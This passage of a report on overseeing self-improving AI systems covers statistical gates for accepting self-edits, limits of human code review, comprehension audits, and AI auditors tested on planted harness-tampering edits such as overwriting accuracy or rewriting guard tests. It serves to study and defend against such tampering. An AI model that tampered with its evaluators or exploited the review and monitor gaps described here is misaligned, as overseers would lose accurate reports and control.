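The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, so the total S grows only when scores stay more than k standard units below the reference. The chart signals when S passes a limit h. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that k = δ/2 is the best choice for detecting a shift of δ standard units. With that choice, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects the shift faster. A slow decline has no single size, so δ/2 is only a guide, and a smaller k suits smaller losses.

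In the earlier example, μ₀ is 80% and σ is 4 points. The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, with every score set equal to its average for simplicity.

| Version | Score | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 76% | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 75% | −1.25 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 74% | −1.50 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 73% | −1.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 72% | −2.00 | 5.25 |

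The CUSUM chart signals at version 8, while a rule that requires one score three standard units below the reference would signal at version 12. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the CUSUM chart also gives fewer false alarms on a stable system, about one per 930 versions compared with one per 740. A panel of five such charts would give a false alarm about every 190 versions.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for pass/fail results updates after every task, so a team can use it on live work. If the failure rate is normally 20% and the team wants to detect a rise to 30%, each failure adds ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 to the total and each success subtracts 0.13. The total never drops below zero.

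The choice of reference matters more than the settings. If the team in the example resets the reference every five versions, S never gets far above 1.5 before it returns to zero, and the score can fall to 60% without a signal. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related failure in long conversations with language models. Answer quality began to fall at the first turn, so the period meant to define normal behaviour already contained the decline. Even with that background decline removed, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A team should therefore take its reference from before the first self-modification and set the limits separately for each underlying model.

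*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that finds fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn. If ability has risen from 50% to 80%, a chart that still compares against 50% will miss a later fall to 60%. One answer is to raise the ability baseline when a person approves a better version and never lower it. Safety measures, which nobody expects to fall, can keep their original baseline.

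### A random walk with a drift term

An ancestor comparison and a CUSUM chart show whether a system has got worse. They can't show whether something keeps pushing it down, such as an editing model that adds a rule every round. Palaeontologists face this problem with fossils, and the models they use come largely from Gene Hunt. In his general random walk, the true score changes by one random step per version:

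xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + sₜ, where the steps sₜ have mean μ and standard deviation σₛ.

After t versions the expected change is tμ, while the random spread is only σₛ√t, so a persistent push eventually stands out.

| Model | Rule | What it would mean for an AI lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Directional change | μ is not zero | Something favours change in one direction |
| Unbiased random walk | μ is zero | Changes accumulate without a preferred direction |
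| Stasis | Scores vary around a fixed level, whatever the previous score was | No lasting change |

The definitions of the two random walks come from *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, and that of stasis from *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia*. An analyst fits all three models to the same lineage and checks which fits best, with a penalty for extra parameters.

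Suppose the mean change from one version to the next is −1 point, with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 37% of versions would still be truly better than their parents. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes the same effect in human evolution, where a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise over short periods and a trend over long ones. After 20 versions the expected loss is 20 points. A random walk with the same standard deviation per step but no bias would have a standard deviation of 3 × √20, or about 13 points, and would fall at least 20 points about 7% of the time. The loss is real in either case, and a team should act on it, but the evidence of a persistent cause is still modest. The expected drift reaches twice its standard error after 36 versions.

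In practice the estimate is harder because the team sees only measured scores. The difference between two successive scores has variance σₛ² + 2σₑ², where σₑ is the measurement error. With 100 tasks σₑ is 4 points, so measurement error contributes 32 to this variance and the real steps only 9. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that with realistic errors the step variance is extremely difficult to estimate, and the estimate is often negative. Analysts then set it to zero. This turns the random walk into a fixed path plus measurement error and may over- or understate the trend.

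Unlike palaeontologists, AI teams can go back and measure an ancestor again. Testing each stored version ten times would cut the contribution of measurement error from 32 to about 3. Teams should also count steps in versions rather than days, since a system may make nine changes one day and none the next.

Sustained directional change is the least common pattern in the fossil record, according to *Approaches to Macroevolution*. This is weak evidence about AI lineages, because a single model with consistent tendencies may write every edit.

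### Spreading one error budget over many changes

Useless edits that pass a test by luck also add up over a long run. A test with a 5% false-accept rate accepts about five of every 100 useless edits. If 10 of 100 edits are useful and the test detects half of those, it accepts on average five useful edits and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so nearly half of the accepted changes do nothing or do harm.

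The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but a self-improving system may run indefinitely. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead give test number k the allowance

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)],

where δ is the error budget for the whole run. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances for an endless series add up to exactly δ. The chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score is then at most δ, since the chance that at least one error occurs can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

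The table uses δ = 5% and the paired test, and shows how many tasks a change must fix if it breaks none.

| Test number | Allowance | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 6 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 25 |

The bar rises slowly, but a benchmark of 100 tasks may not have 18 left to fix. Wu and colleagues also give a general formula for the number of tasks that is enough to detect a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

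n > (2/μ²)(√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

Under this formula, detecting a 5-point gain 80% of the time takes about 8,100 tasks at the first test and 18,200 at the hundredth. The formula is cautious, and paired results with little disagreement need fewer tasks.

The guarantee holds only if the team freezes the candidate before drawing the test data and fixes the allowance before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted tests must also use up their allowance, and a restart must not reset the counter to one. The system must be unable to edit the evaluator or the budget accounts, and any change to the evaluator needs a separate argument. In simulations of a numerical solver that adjusted its own settings for 40 rounds, a gate without the confirmation step accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The trial on a real learning system, an image classifier, had only two attempts, one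 accepted and one rejected, so it shows little about long runs.

### Safeguards for self-improving systems

*PACE* (2026) uses a test that a team can stop at any moment. The test starts with a notional stake of 1, bets on the candidate at each paired task, and accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α. A useless candidate has at most probability α of ever being accepted, however often the team checks. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so false acceptances can still accumulate over a run.

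Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point to a further source of error. Most systems reuse the same tasks every round, so later candidates are partly a product of those tasks, and ordinary tests no longer apply. Their method, REUSE, tells the system only whether each candidate passed, and no scores or task results. Past decisions are then the only route by which the test tasks can influence new candidates, and the number of possible decision histories is countable. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each candidate gets the allowance

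δₜ,ₚ = α wₜ vₚ / [C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ⁺¹], with wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)],

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place p acceptances in the earlier rounds. In round 10, after two acceptances and with four candidates a round, a 5% budget leaves each candidate about 0.0000016%. If half of that goes to the paired test, a change must fix 27 tasks and break none.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that repeatedly revised a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds of up to eight candidates. They used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether each accepted change was a true improvement. The table gives the results for 30 runs with 2,000 test examples.

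| Gate | Acceptances per run | False acceptances, all runs | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round's candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Parent selection as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% budget split equally over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE does much better than the equal split, probably because it uses more of its budget early, when large gains are available. In round 1 its allowance per candidate is 50 times larger. REUSE also keeps a running total of the smallest gain over the starting version that the evidence supports. Overseers can see this total, but the system never does. The experiment used a small model to adjust a conventional classifier, and nobody has shown that the method works for agents that rewrite their own code.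 HarnessX, for instance, relies on detailed logs of failed tasks, so it would need a separate set of tasks for diagnosis.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST that allows some errors in return for more progress. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower performance by at least a set amount. They tested it on agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds. A simple gate that accepted any higher score accepted changes that were not improvements 45.59% of the time on average, against 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average gain, 24.84 points, although the simple gate gained more in two of the six settings. Two gates built on the method of Wu and colleagues accepted three changes in total across all runs. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the true improvements.

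Its guarantee doesn't rule out slow decline. The experiments set the tolerated loss at 10 points per change, so a one-point loss doesn't count as an error, and all 20 versions in the opening example could pass without breaking the guarantee. No such decline occurred in the experiments, where the largest average fall from a peak was 0.27 points, but a run of 30 rounds is short. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to calculate its exact value from data.

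Other proposals have less evidence behind them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a shared error budget with a trend test that makes the gate stricter when the baseline's own score is shifting. The paper states that this combination has no proof of safety when the system chooses its own edits. *The Darwin–Gödel Discovery Machine* proposes statistical limits on changes to a drug-discovery program, but its reported experiment, on four starting molecules, tested the molecule search, not those limits. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) establishes a theoretical limit by proving that general guarantees about performance on new data survive self-modification only if there is a fixed bound on the capacity of everything the system can turn itself into. Capacity here means roughly how many different patterns a learner can fit.

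Each of these gates tests a single score, usually ability. A change that improves that score can pass while lowering the refusal rate by a point, and the error budget does not account for that drop. Sun and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both leave safety measures to later work. Until the gates cover these measures, a team has to run the ancestor comparison and the CUSUM chart separately on each one.

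## How much human reviewers can read and understand

A chart of scores can show that a system has got worse, but people have to read the changes to find out why, and they have to judge important changes before they go live. People read code slowly, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much they can review.

### The arithmetic of reading

The review time a system needs is

hours per day = (changes per day × lines per change) / lines read per hour.

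Most research on reading rates is old. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises studies of code inspection, in which people check a program line by line for errors. In a 1991 study, inspectors reading 150 lines an hour found errors in 3.7% of the lines. At 450 lines an hour they found errors in 1.5%, and at 750 in 0.8%. Inspectors therefore found roughly six errors an hour at all three speeds, and the faster readers missed more of the errors in the code they covered.

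*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports newer figures from one organisation, where reviewers found 68% of defects at a little over 200 lines an hour and 14% at more than 700. The slower reviewers were checking a colleague's code and the faster ones their own, so speed probably explains only part of the difference. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends at most 500 lines an hour and 400 lines per review. The table uses 200 lines an hour for careful reading and 500 for the fastest pace any of these sources recommends.

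| Case | Changes a day | Lines per change | Hours a day at 200 lines an hour | Hours a day at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-improving agent | 5.7 | 100 (assumed) | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| The same agent, ten times as fast | 57 | 100 (assumed) | 29 | 11 |
| One engineer directing coding agents | 3.5 | 670 | 12 | 4.7 |

The first row shows the pace of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran 80 rounds in two weeks. At that pace, one person could read each day's changes in a morning.

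The last row comes from OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, which describes how a small team used coding agents to build a software project from an empty repository. After five months, the project had about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that wait for a reviewer), and each engineer got through 3.5 pull requests a day. Reading all of that code carefully would take an engineer about 12 hours a day. The true load could be higher, because the million lines exclude code that the agents wrote and later deleted.

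Few developers have that much time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft in July and August, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 200 lines an hour, that is enough time to review 1,200 to 2,000 lines a week, while one engineer on the OpenAI project produced nearly 12,000 in five days.

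Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In a July note about these figures, METR (2026) lists possible reasons for the overstatement. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and much of it may be low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. If the code is twice as long as it needs to be, an eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in useful work, but reviewers still have eight times as many lines to read. They can reasonably spend less time on low-stakes code, provided somebody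 has checked that it is low-stakes.

Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, as one would expect when only one part of a job speeds up. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If agents cut the writing to one hour, the job takes three hours instead of ten, and review takes up two of them. Even if the writing took no time, the job could go at most five times as fast unless people reviewed faster. Developers seem to feel the effect. Newman and colleagues found that 42% of the developers they asked felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% felt it less often.

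OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, staff who did nothing but watch agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But the intervention rate is a poor measure of understanding, because someone can tell an agent to try again after a failed test without understanding what the agent wrote.

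### Whether attention lasts

People may also read agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect on the code-hosting site GitHub. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Reviewers could approve a pull request, ask for changes, or only comment.

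The approval rate rose 14.5 points, from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approvals was smaller, at 6.7 points (from 30.1% to 36.8%), when Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

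The reviewers may have been right to approve more. The agents received updates during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues ran several checks, but most of them bear on other explanations:

- Human-written code in the same projects. Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of people's changes fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Improving agents would produce the same pattern.
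- Size of the changes. The median size stayed flat, so later changes weren't easier because they were shorter. Agents could still have written better code at the same length.
- Experience against date. For 343 reviewers, the researchers estimated how approval depended on the number of reviews the person had done and on the calendar date. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did.

Only the third check is evidence against the explanation that the agents improved, since improvement should show up as an effect of the date. This evidence is fairly weak, because half of the 400 people had done 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience rises along with the date. The increase was also clear only for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the range of uncertainty included zero.

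Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly. A team could test its reviewers for habituation by planting known bugs among ordinary changes and checking whether they catch fewer as they gain experience. Until it does, an overseer shouldn't take a rising approval rate as evidence that the system is getting better.

Other GitHub data point the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. The two findings can both be true, because this one measures whether anybody reviewed the code and the earlier one measures how closely they did. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined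 the code was the developer who had launched the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written code was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an author checking their own work, agents' code gets independent review less often than human-written code does.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) has the largest data set, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. The paper compares the nine months to June 2026 with early 2024, before coding agents were common.

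| Who submitted the change | Share with a human review | Human comments per line, compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contributors, no visible AI use | About 80% throughout | 46% |
| Ordinary contributors, visible AI use | Median 8.1 points lower | 36% |
| Accounts with 300 or more merged changes in a quarter | Under 30% | Too few comments to compare |

The accounts in the last row probably include many people who run large numbers of agents, but Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone. The review rate for these accounts was already only about 50% in early 2024. Among projects active throughout the study, the recent median was 40%.

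The 8.1-point gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, regardless of how many changes they submit. In an invented example, Ana submits 90 changes with AI and 10 without, and colleagues review 60% of each kind. Ben submits 10 with AI and 90 without, and colleagues review 90% of each kind. Pooled together, 63% of the AI changes and 87% of the others get a review, although each person's AI and non-AI changes are reviewed at the same rate. If Ana and Ben count equally, both rates are 75%. The real gap therefore probably reflects who submits AI changes and where, more than any reluctance to review AI code. But only the pooled figure shows how much code enters a project without a second person reading it.

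Growth in the amount of code can also explain the fall in comments. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, or 2.83 times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, comments per line would have dropped to 1/2.83, or about 35% of the old rate, which is close to the 36% for AI changes. The two figures cover slightly different groups, so the match is rough, but it suggests that reviewers are putting in about the same effort and spreading it over much more code.

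### Why generated code is harder to judge

A careful reviewer can understand what each line of a change does without knowing whether the change is right, and so can approve a bad one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separates the correctness of a change from its reviewability, meaning whether the reviewer has the reasons, test evidence and accountable author needed to judge it. In its survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, AI authorship alone wasn't grounds for rejection, and most of the respondents' concerns were about missing reasons, tests and ownership. If the author doesn't supply these, the reviewer has to, and the paper calls this extra work "reviewability debt".

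The reason for a change is often the hardest part to supply. A reviewer can ask a person who wrote code what it was meant to do and check the code against the answer, but a developer who submits an agent's code may not know. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of respondents said that at least half the time, an author couldn't explain or justify a change. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 49% said this happened more often and 26% said less often. One of the 24 developers they interviewed had asked authors about their code and been told that the AI had done it and they had left it that way.

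The same survey found that written descriptions of changes had improved. 20% of respondents said descriptions lacked necessary context more often than before, while 47% said this happened less often. This is probably because agents can write a fluent description of any change. The reviewer therefore gets a better description from an author who knows less about the change, and the description may still leave out what matters, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's comment about "structured format" did.

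Polished code can also make reviewers less careful. Untidy code used to be a warning sign, but generated code is usually tidy whether or not it works. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected, developers describe approving code faster because it looked professional, and they say subtle errors are harder to catch than obvious ones. The study reports these beliefs without testing them, and it used language models to sort its 3,100 documents, some of which AI may have written. Newman and colleagues' survey gives some support, with 40% of respondents saying they met subtly incorrect code more often than before and 26% less often. In one case, an AI-written change fixed a bug but would have altered how nearly everyone viewed their email, and the team noticed only after merging it.

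Reviewers have also lost a reasonable shortcut, which was to read an experienced colleague's code more lightly than a beginner's. One interviewee at Microsoft now gives every change the scrutiny they would give an intern's, because they can't tell how involved the author was. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This modest difference could mean that the AI-generated code had more faults or that its purpose was harder to work out.

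This problem is more severe in self-improving systems, where a change may have no human author. In our invented example, version 42 cut test output to its last 200 lines. The change was 14 lines long and had a sensible reason and good evidence, so most reviewers would approve it. To object, a reviewer would have to know that some tools print the important error at the top of their output.

Many reviewers cope by leaving the details to AI tools and concentrating on design and purpose. In the Microsoft survey, 71% said their reviews had moved in that direction and 14% disagreed. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this has a drawback even when the reviewer pays full attention, because nobody develops a line-by-line understanding of the code. Leaving the details to AI tools is also risky when a system could benefit from cheating, because tampering can take only a line or two in an otherwise harmless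 change.

### Whether the skill fades

People learn to review code largely by writing it and by having others review theirs, and both are becoming less common. Anthropic quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. In the Microsoft survey, 62% agreed that review felt less like a chance to mentor authors, and 19% disagreed. Half said review was less useful for learning new ways to write code, and 28% disagreed. Forty-three percent said it had become less useful for understanding their own codebase, and 38% disagreed.

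Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop in which large volumes of code lead to shallow reviews, reviewers learn less from them, and the next reviews are shallower still. They present it as a hypothesis for others to test. The best experimental evidence on a related question comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. The developers who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The experiments show that people can fail to gain a skill when AI does the work, but not how quickly experts lose one, which matters more to a company whose reviewers learned their trade before 2023.

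A team would find such a loss hard to notice, because it can approve changes for months without having to explain any of them and find out what it doesn't know only when something breaks. Another employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

### Examining people instead of code

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit to find this out sooner. Independent auditors pick a research or engineering contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and ask the people responsible to explain it. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for it, however much of it AI did.

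The auditors first read the code, experiment logs and decision records without notifying the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up. The team may use software to find and display its work but not to produce answers. Team members must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after approving the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

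The required depth varies by area. The questions in this table are invented and use version 42 as the example.

| Area | Depth required | A possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Thorough | Which other tools depend on the full test output? |
| Behaviour of the code | Thorough | What happens if the error is in the first line? |
| Process | Thorough | Why 200 lines, and what else did the system try? |
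| Key findings | Good familiarity | Which tasks got worse? |
| Analysis of results | Good familiarity | Why did tasks 8 and 33 fail? |
| Causes inside the model | No more than the field knows | None |

A team can pass without fully understanding modern AI models, because it only has to understand what it built and decided (last row). The members answer as a group, so each question needs only one member who can answer it adequately.

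The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass means that somebody could answer adequately in every area they examined. A conditional pass means there is a gap in a less important area, or one left by a colleague who has gone, and it comes with a deadline for closing the gap. A single serious gap in a central area means failure. Version 42 would fail because a rule accepted it and no person read it. Most changes in most self-improving systems would fail for the same reason, which suggests that auditors should treat all the changes between two human-approved versions as one contribution. They could then ask how the later version differs from the earlier one, which reviews of single changes miss.

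After a failure, the company must pause development of the work and the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team shows that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release, and the company must roll back the affected releases and add safeguards. The work also goes on hold if the meeting doesn't happen in time. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no penalty, partly because people who fear punishment would have more reason to rehearse answers or hide what they don't know.

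Nobody has yet tried this kind of audit at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would probably find at least one failure if one in ten contributions would fail. If the pilot found none, the company couldn't tell whether its staff understood their work or the audit was poor at detecting gaps in their understanding.

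The time needed is another weakness. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or around 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. An auditor who spent all 45 hours reading code at 200 lines an hour would cover 9,000 lines, or about 13 pull requests of the size in the OpenAI project. Auditors would therefore depend on summaries and searches, as other reviewers do, and could examine only a small sample of a company's work.

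The result also depends on who audits. There are few leading AI companies, and an auditor who needs their fees or voluntary cooperation has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors the company doesn't choose, and eventually a legal requirement, because a company racing its competitors could otherwise weaken the standard a little each year.

A team can understand its work well enough to pass and still be wrong, since the rubric explicitly doesn't count errors of scientific judgement as failures. A team that understands the intended design can also miss a well-hidden change. Because one person's answer is enough, a contribution can pass when only one employee understands it. If that employee leaves and the system is important, the proposal gives the others about two months to learn what the employee knew.

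Staff who know that an audit may come might also read more of what they approve, though this is untested here. In experiments from the 1990s that the proposal cites, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully.

### The case for automation

AI work also leaves much better records than human work. A programmer who wrote a function by hand two years ago may have forgotten why they wrote it that way, and there will be no record of the versions they tried and abandoned. An agent's log has the commands, the test results and the failed attempts. People can't read such logs in full, but they can search them for answers to particular questions, such as when an error first appeared and what the agent did next.

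The logs also record what people did, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest using them to measure how often and how long staff inspect an agent's output, how precisely they specify the work, and how much they question the agent. This would have been hard to collect from engineers working by hand. No company publishes such measures. A steady figure wouldn't prove that anyone understood the work, but auditors could use a sudden drop to decide where to look.

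Automation can also give people more time to review. Suppose a developer spends 25 hours a week writing code and eight reviewing it. If agents take over 20 of the writing hours and the developer spends them all on review, review time rises to 28 hours, enough to read 5,600 lines carefully each week instead of 1,600. That is 3.5 times as much, still far short of an eightfold rise in code. Reaching that figure would also require the developer to read carefully for 28 hours a week. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* gives a general rule of no more than two hours for a single inspection, including preparation.

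In practice, the extra time doesn't seem to go to review automatically. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI to help them review were no more able to keep up than those who didn't. The AI users reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because people with the longest queues were the first to try it. Even so, 78% of them said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Among measures other than AI review tools, respondents most often found it helpful to expect authors to check their own changes before submitting them and to give reviewers more context on what the author intended. About a quarter of those who answered put each of these among the two most helpful. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the practices led to fewer defects.

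*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes a more radical view, arguing that people should stop inspecting code because coding agents have made it obsolete. It also points out that review was never very good at finding deep faults. One study it cites concluded that code reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" in the sense of serious errors in logic. Reviewers mostly commented on style, suggested small improvements and asked what the author meant. This is a fair criticism of ordinary review. The higher detection rates in the inspection studies came from slow, formal readings that most companies gave up long ago.

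But the same research found that the main benefits of review were that it spread knowledge among colleagues and made code easier to maintain. If an AI reviewer takes over the search for bugs, quality may suffer little, but the company may lose its main way of keeping people informed about their own systems. One developer in the Microsoft interviews had built a review agent but was reluctant to let it run every day unattended, because they learned what was happening in the product mainly by reading other people's changes.

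## What AI auditors can check for people

An AI auditor is a model that inspects changes made by another AI system. It can read every change within minutes for a few cents, while people review only a sample and seem to comment less on each line than they used to. How far a team can rely on an auditor depends on its recall (the share of bad changes it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of good changes it flags).

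*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* provides the most direct measurements. Xing Wang, Xiaoyi Zhang and Jie Shao tested ten auditors on changes with known faults, then used one of them to audit the published runs of five AI systems.

### Seven ways to break a harness

Wang, Zhang and Shao give every bad edit two labels. The role is the operation that goes wrong, and the obligation is the condition that the edit breaks. Of the roles, execution loads and runs a version, evaluation turns its output into scores, selection decides which versions to keep, recording writes the history, and propagation passes versions, notes or memory on to later rounds. The example edits in this table are invented, except the one that overwrites the accuracy, which comes from the study.

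| Obligation | What has to hold | An edit that breaks it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Counts a task as solved if the program runs at all | Evaluation |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Saves the accuracy as 1.0 whatever the tests found | Recording |
| Procedural integrity | Each step follows the procedure set for it | Retries failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt | Execution |
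| Access boundaries | Actions stay within what the system may reach | Copies hidden test answers into the next version's notes | Propagation |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | Rewrites a guard test so that it always passes | Evaluation |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Credits version 50 with version 47's results | Recording |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing when a decision is made | Drops crashed tasks before comparing candidates | Selection |

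An auditor can assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the change. The labels don't depend on what the model intended or whether the score went up. An accidental bug that saves the wrong version's results therefore counts as tampering, so the term covers more than cheating. Version 42 in the invented example, which trimmed test output and hid early error messages, would pass because its reported results were accurate, even though the change made the agent worse at some tasks.

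### Faults planted in real changes

Real changes aren't labelled with their faults, so the researchers planted known ones. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagents and AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each. One edit in each pair breaks a chosen obligation. The other goes in the same place and appears to do the same job, but breaks no obligation. For the edit that saves the accuracy as 1.0, a harmless partner might round the true accuracy to three decimal places. Without these partners, an auditor could have done well just by recognising code in Sol's style.

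The researchers then set two tasks. In classification, the auditor is given the whole change, the original files and the line numbers of one segment, and decides whether that segment was tampered with. In localisation, it has to find the tampered lines without being given line numbers, which is what an overseer needs. Each test had about 1,800 samples.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localisation recall | False-positive rate | Cost of localisation test |
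|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

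Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate when told where to look, at 90.4%. When the auditors had to find the edits unaided, recall ranged from 24.8% to 86.7%, and the two models with the best recall also flagged more than 9% of the paired harmless edits. The trained version of Qwen had competitive recall, but it also flagged four in five harmless edits, so people would still have to read nearly everything. The tenth auditor, a simple classifier that works from word patterns, was right 56.2% of the time, so tampering apparently can't be recognized by its wording alone.

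Even the good auditors often misidentified what was wrong. Sol named the right obligation for 61.3% of the planted faults and the right role for 49.2%. Both figures count missed faults as wrong answers, so among the faults Sol found, the shares are about 71% and 57%. A reviewer can use a flag to decide where to look, but shouldn't trust the reason attached to it. If a company used the auditor's labels to send recording faults to one team and evaluation faults to another, about four flags in ten would go to the wrong team.

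Wang, Zhang and Shao prefer Luna to Sol because it costs about 3% as much, with recall 11.8 points lower. That tradeoff may be sensible for a company with hundreds of thousands of changes to audit, but for a single self-improving agent the savings look too small to justify the lower recall. At roughly 13.5 cents a sample, Sol could audit all 80 rounds of a Darwin Gödel Machine run for about $11, while the run itself costs about $22,000.

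### What the flags on real runs mean

The researchers then gave Luna every round of the main published runs.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Prominent role (share of findings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) |
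| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

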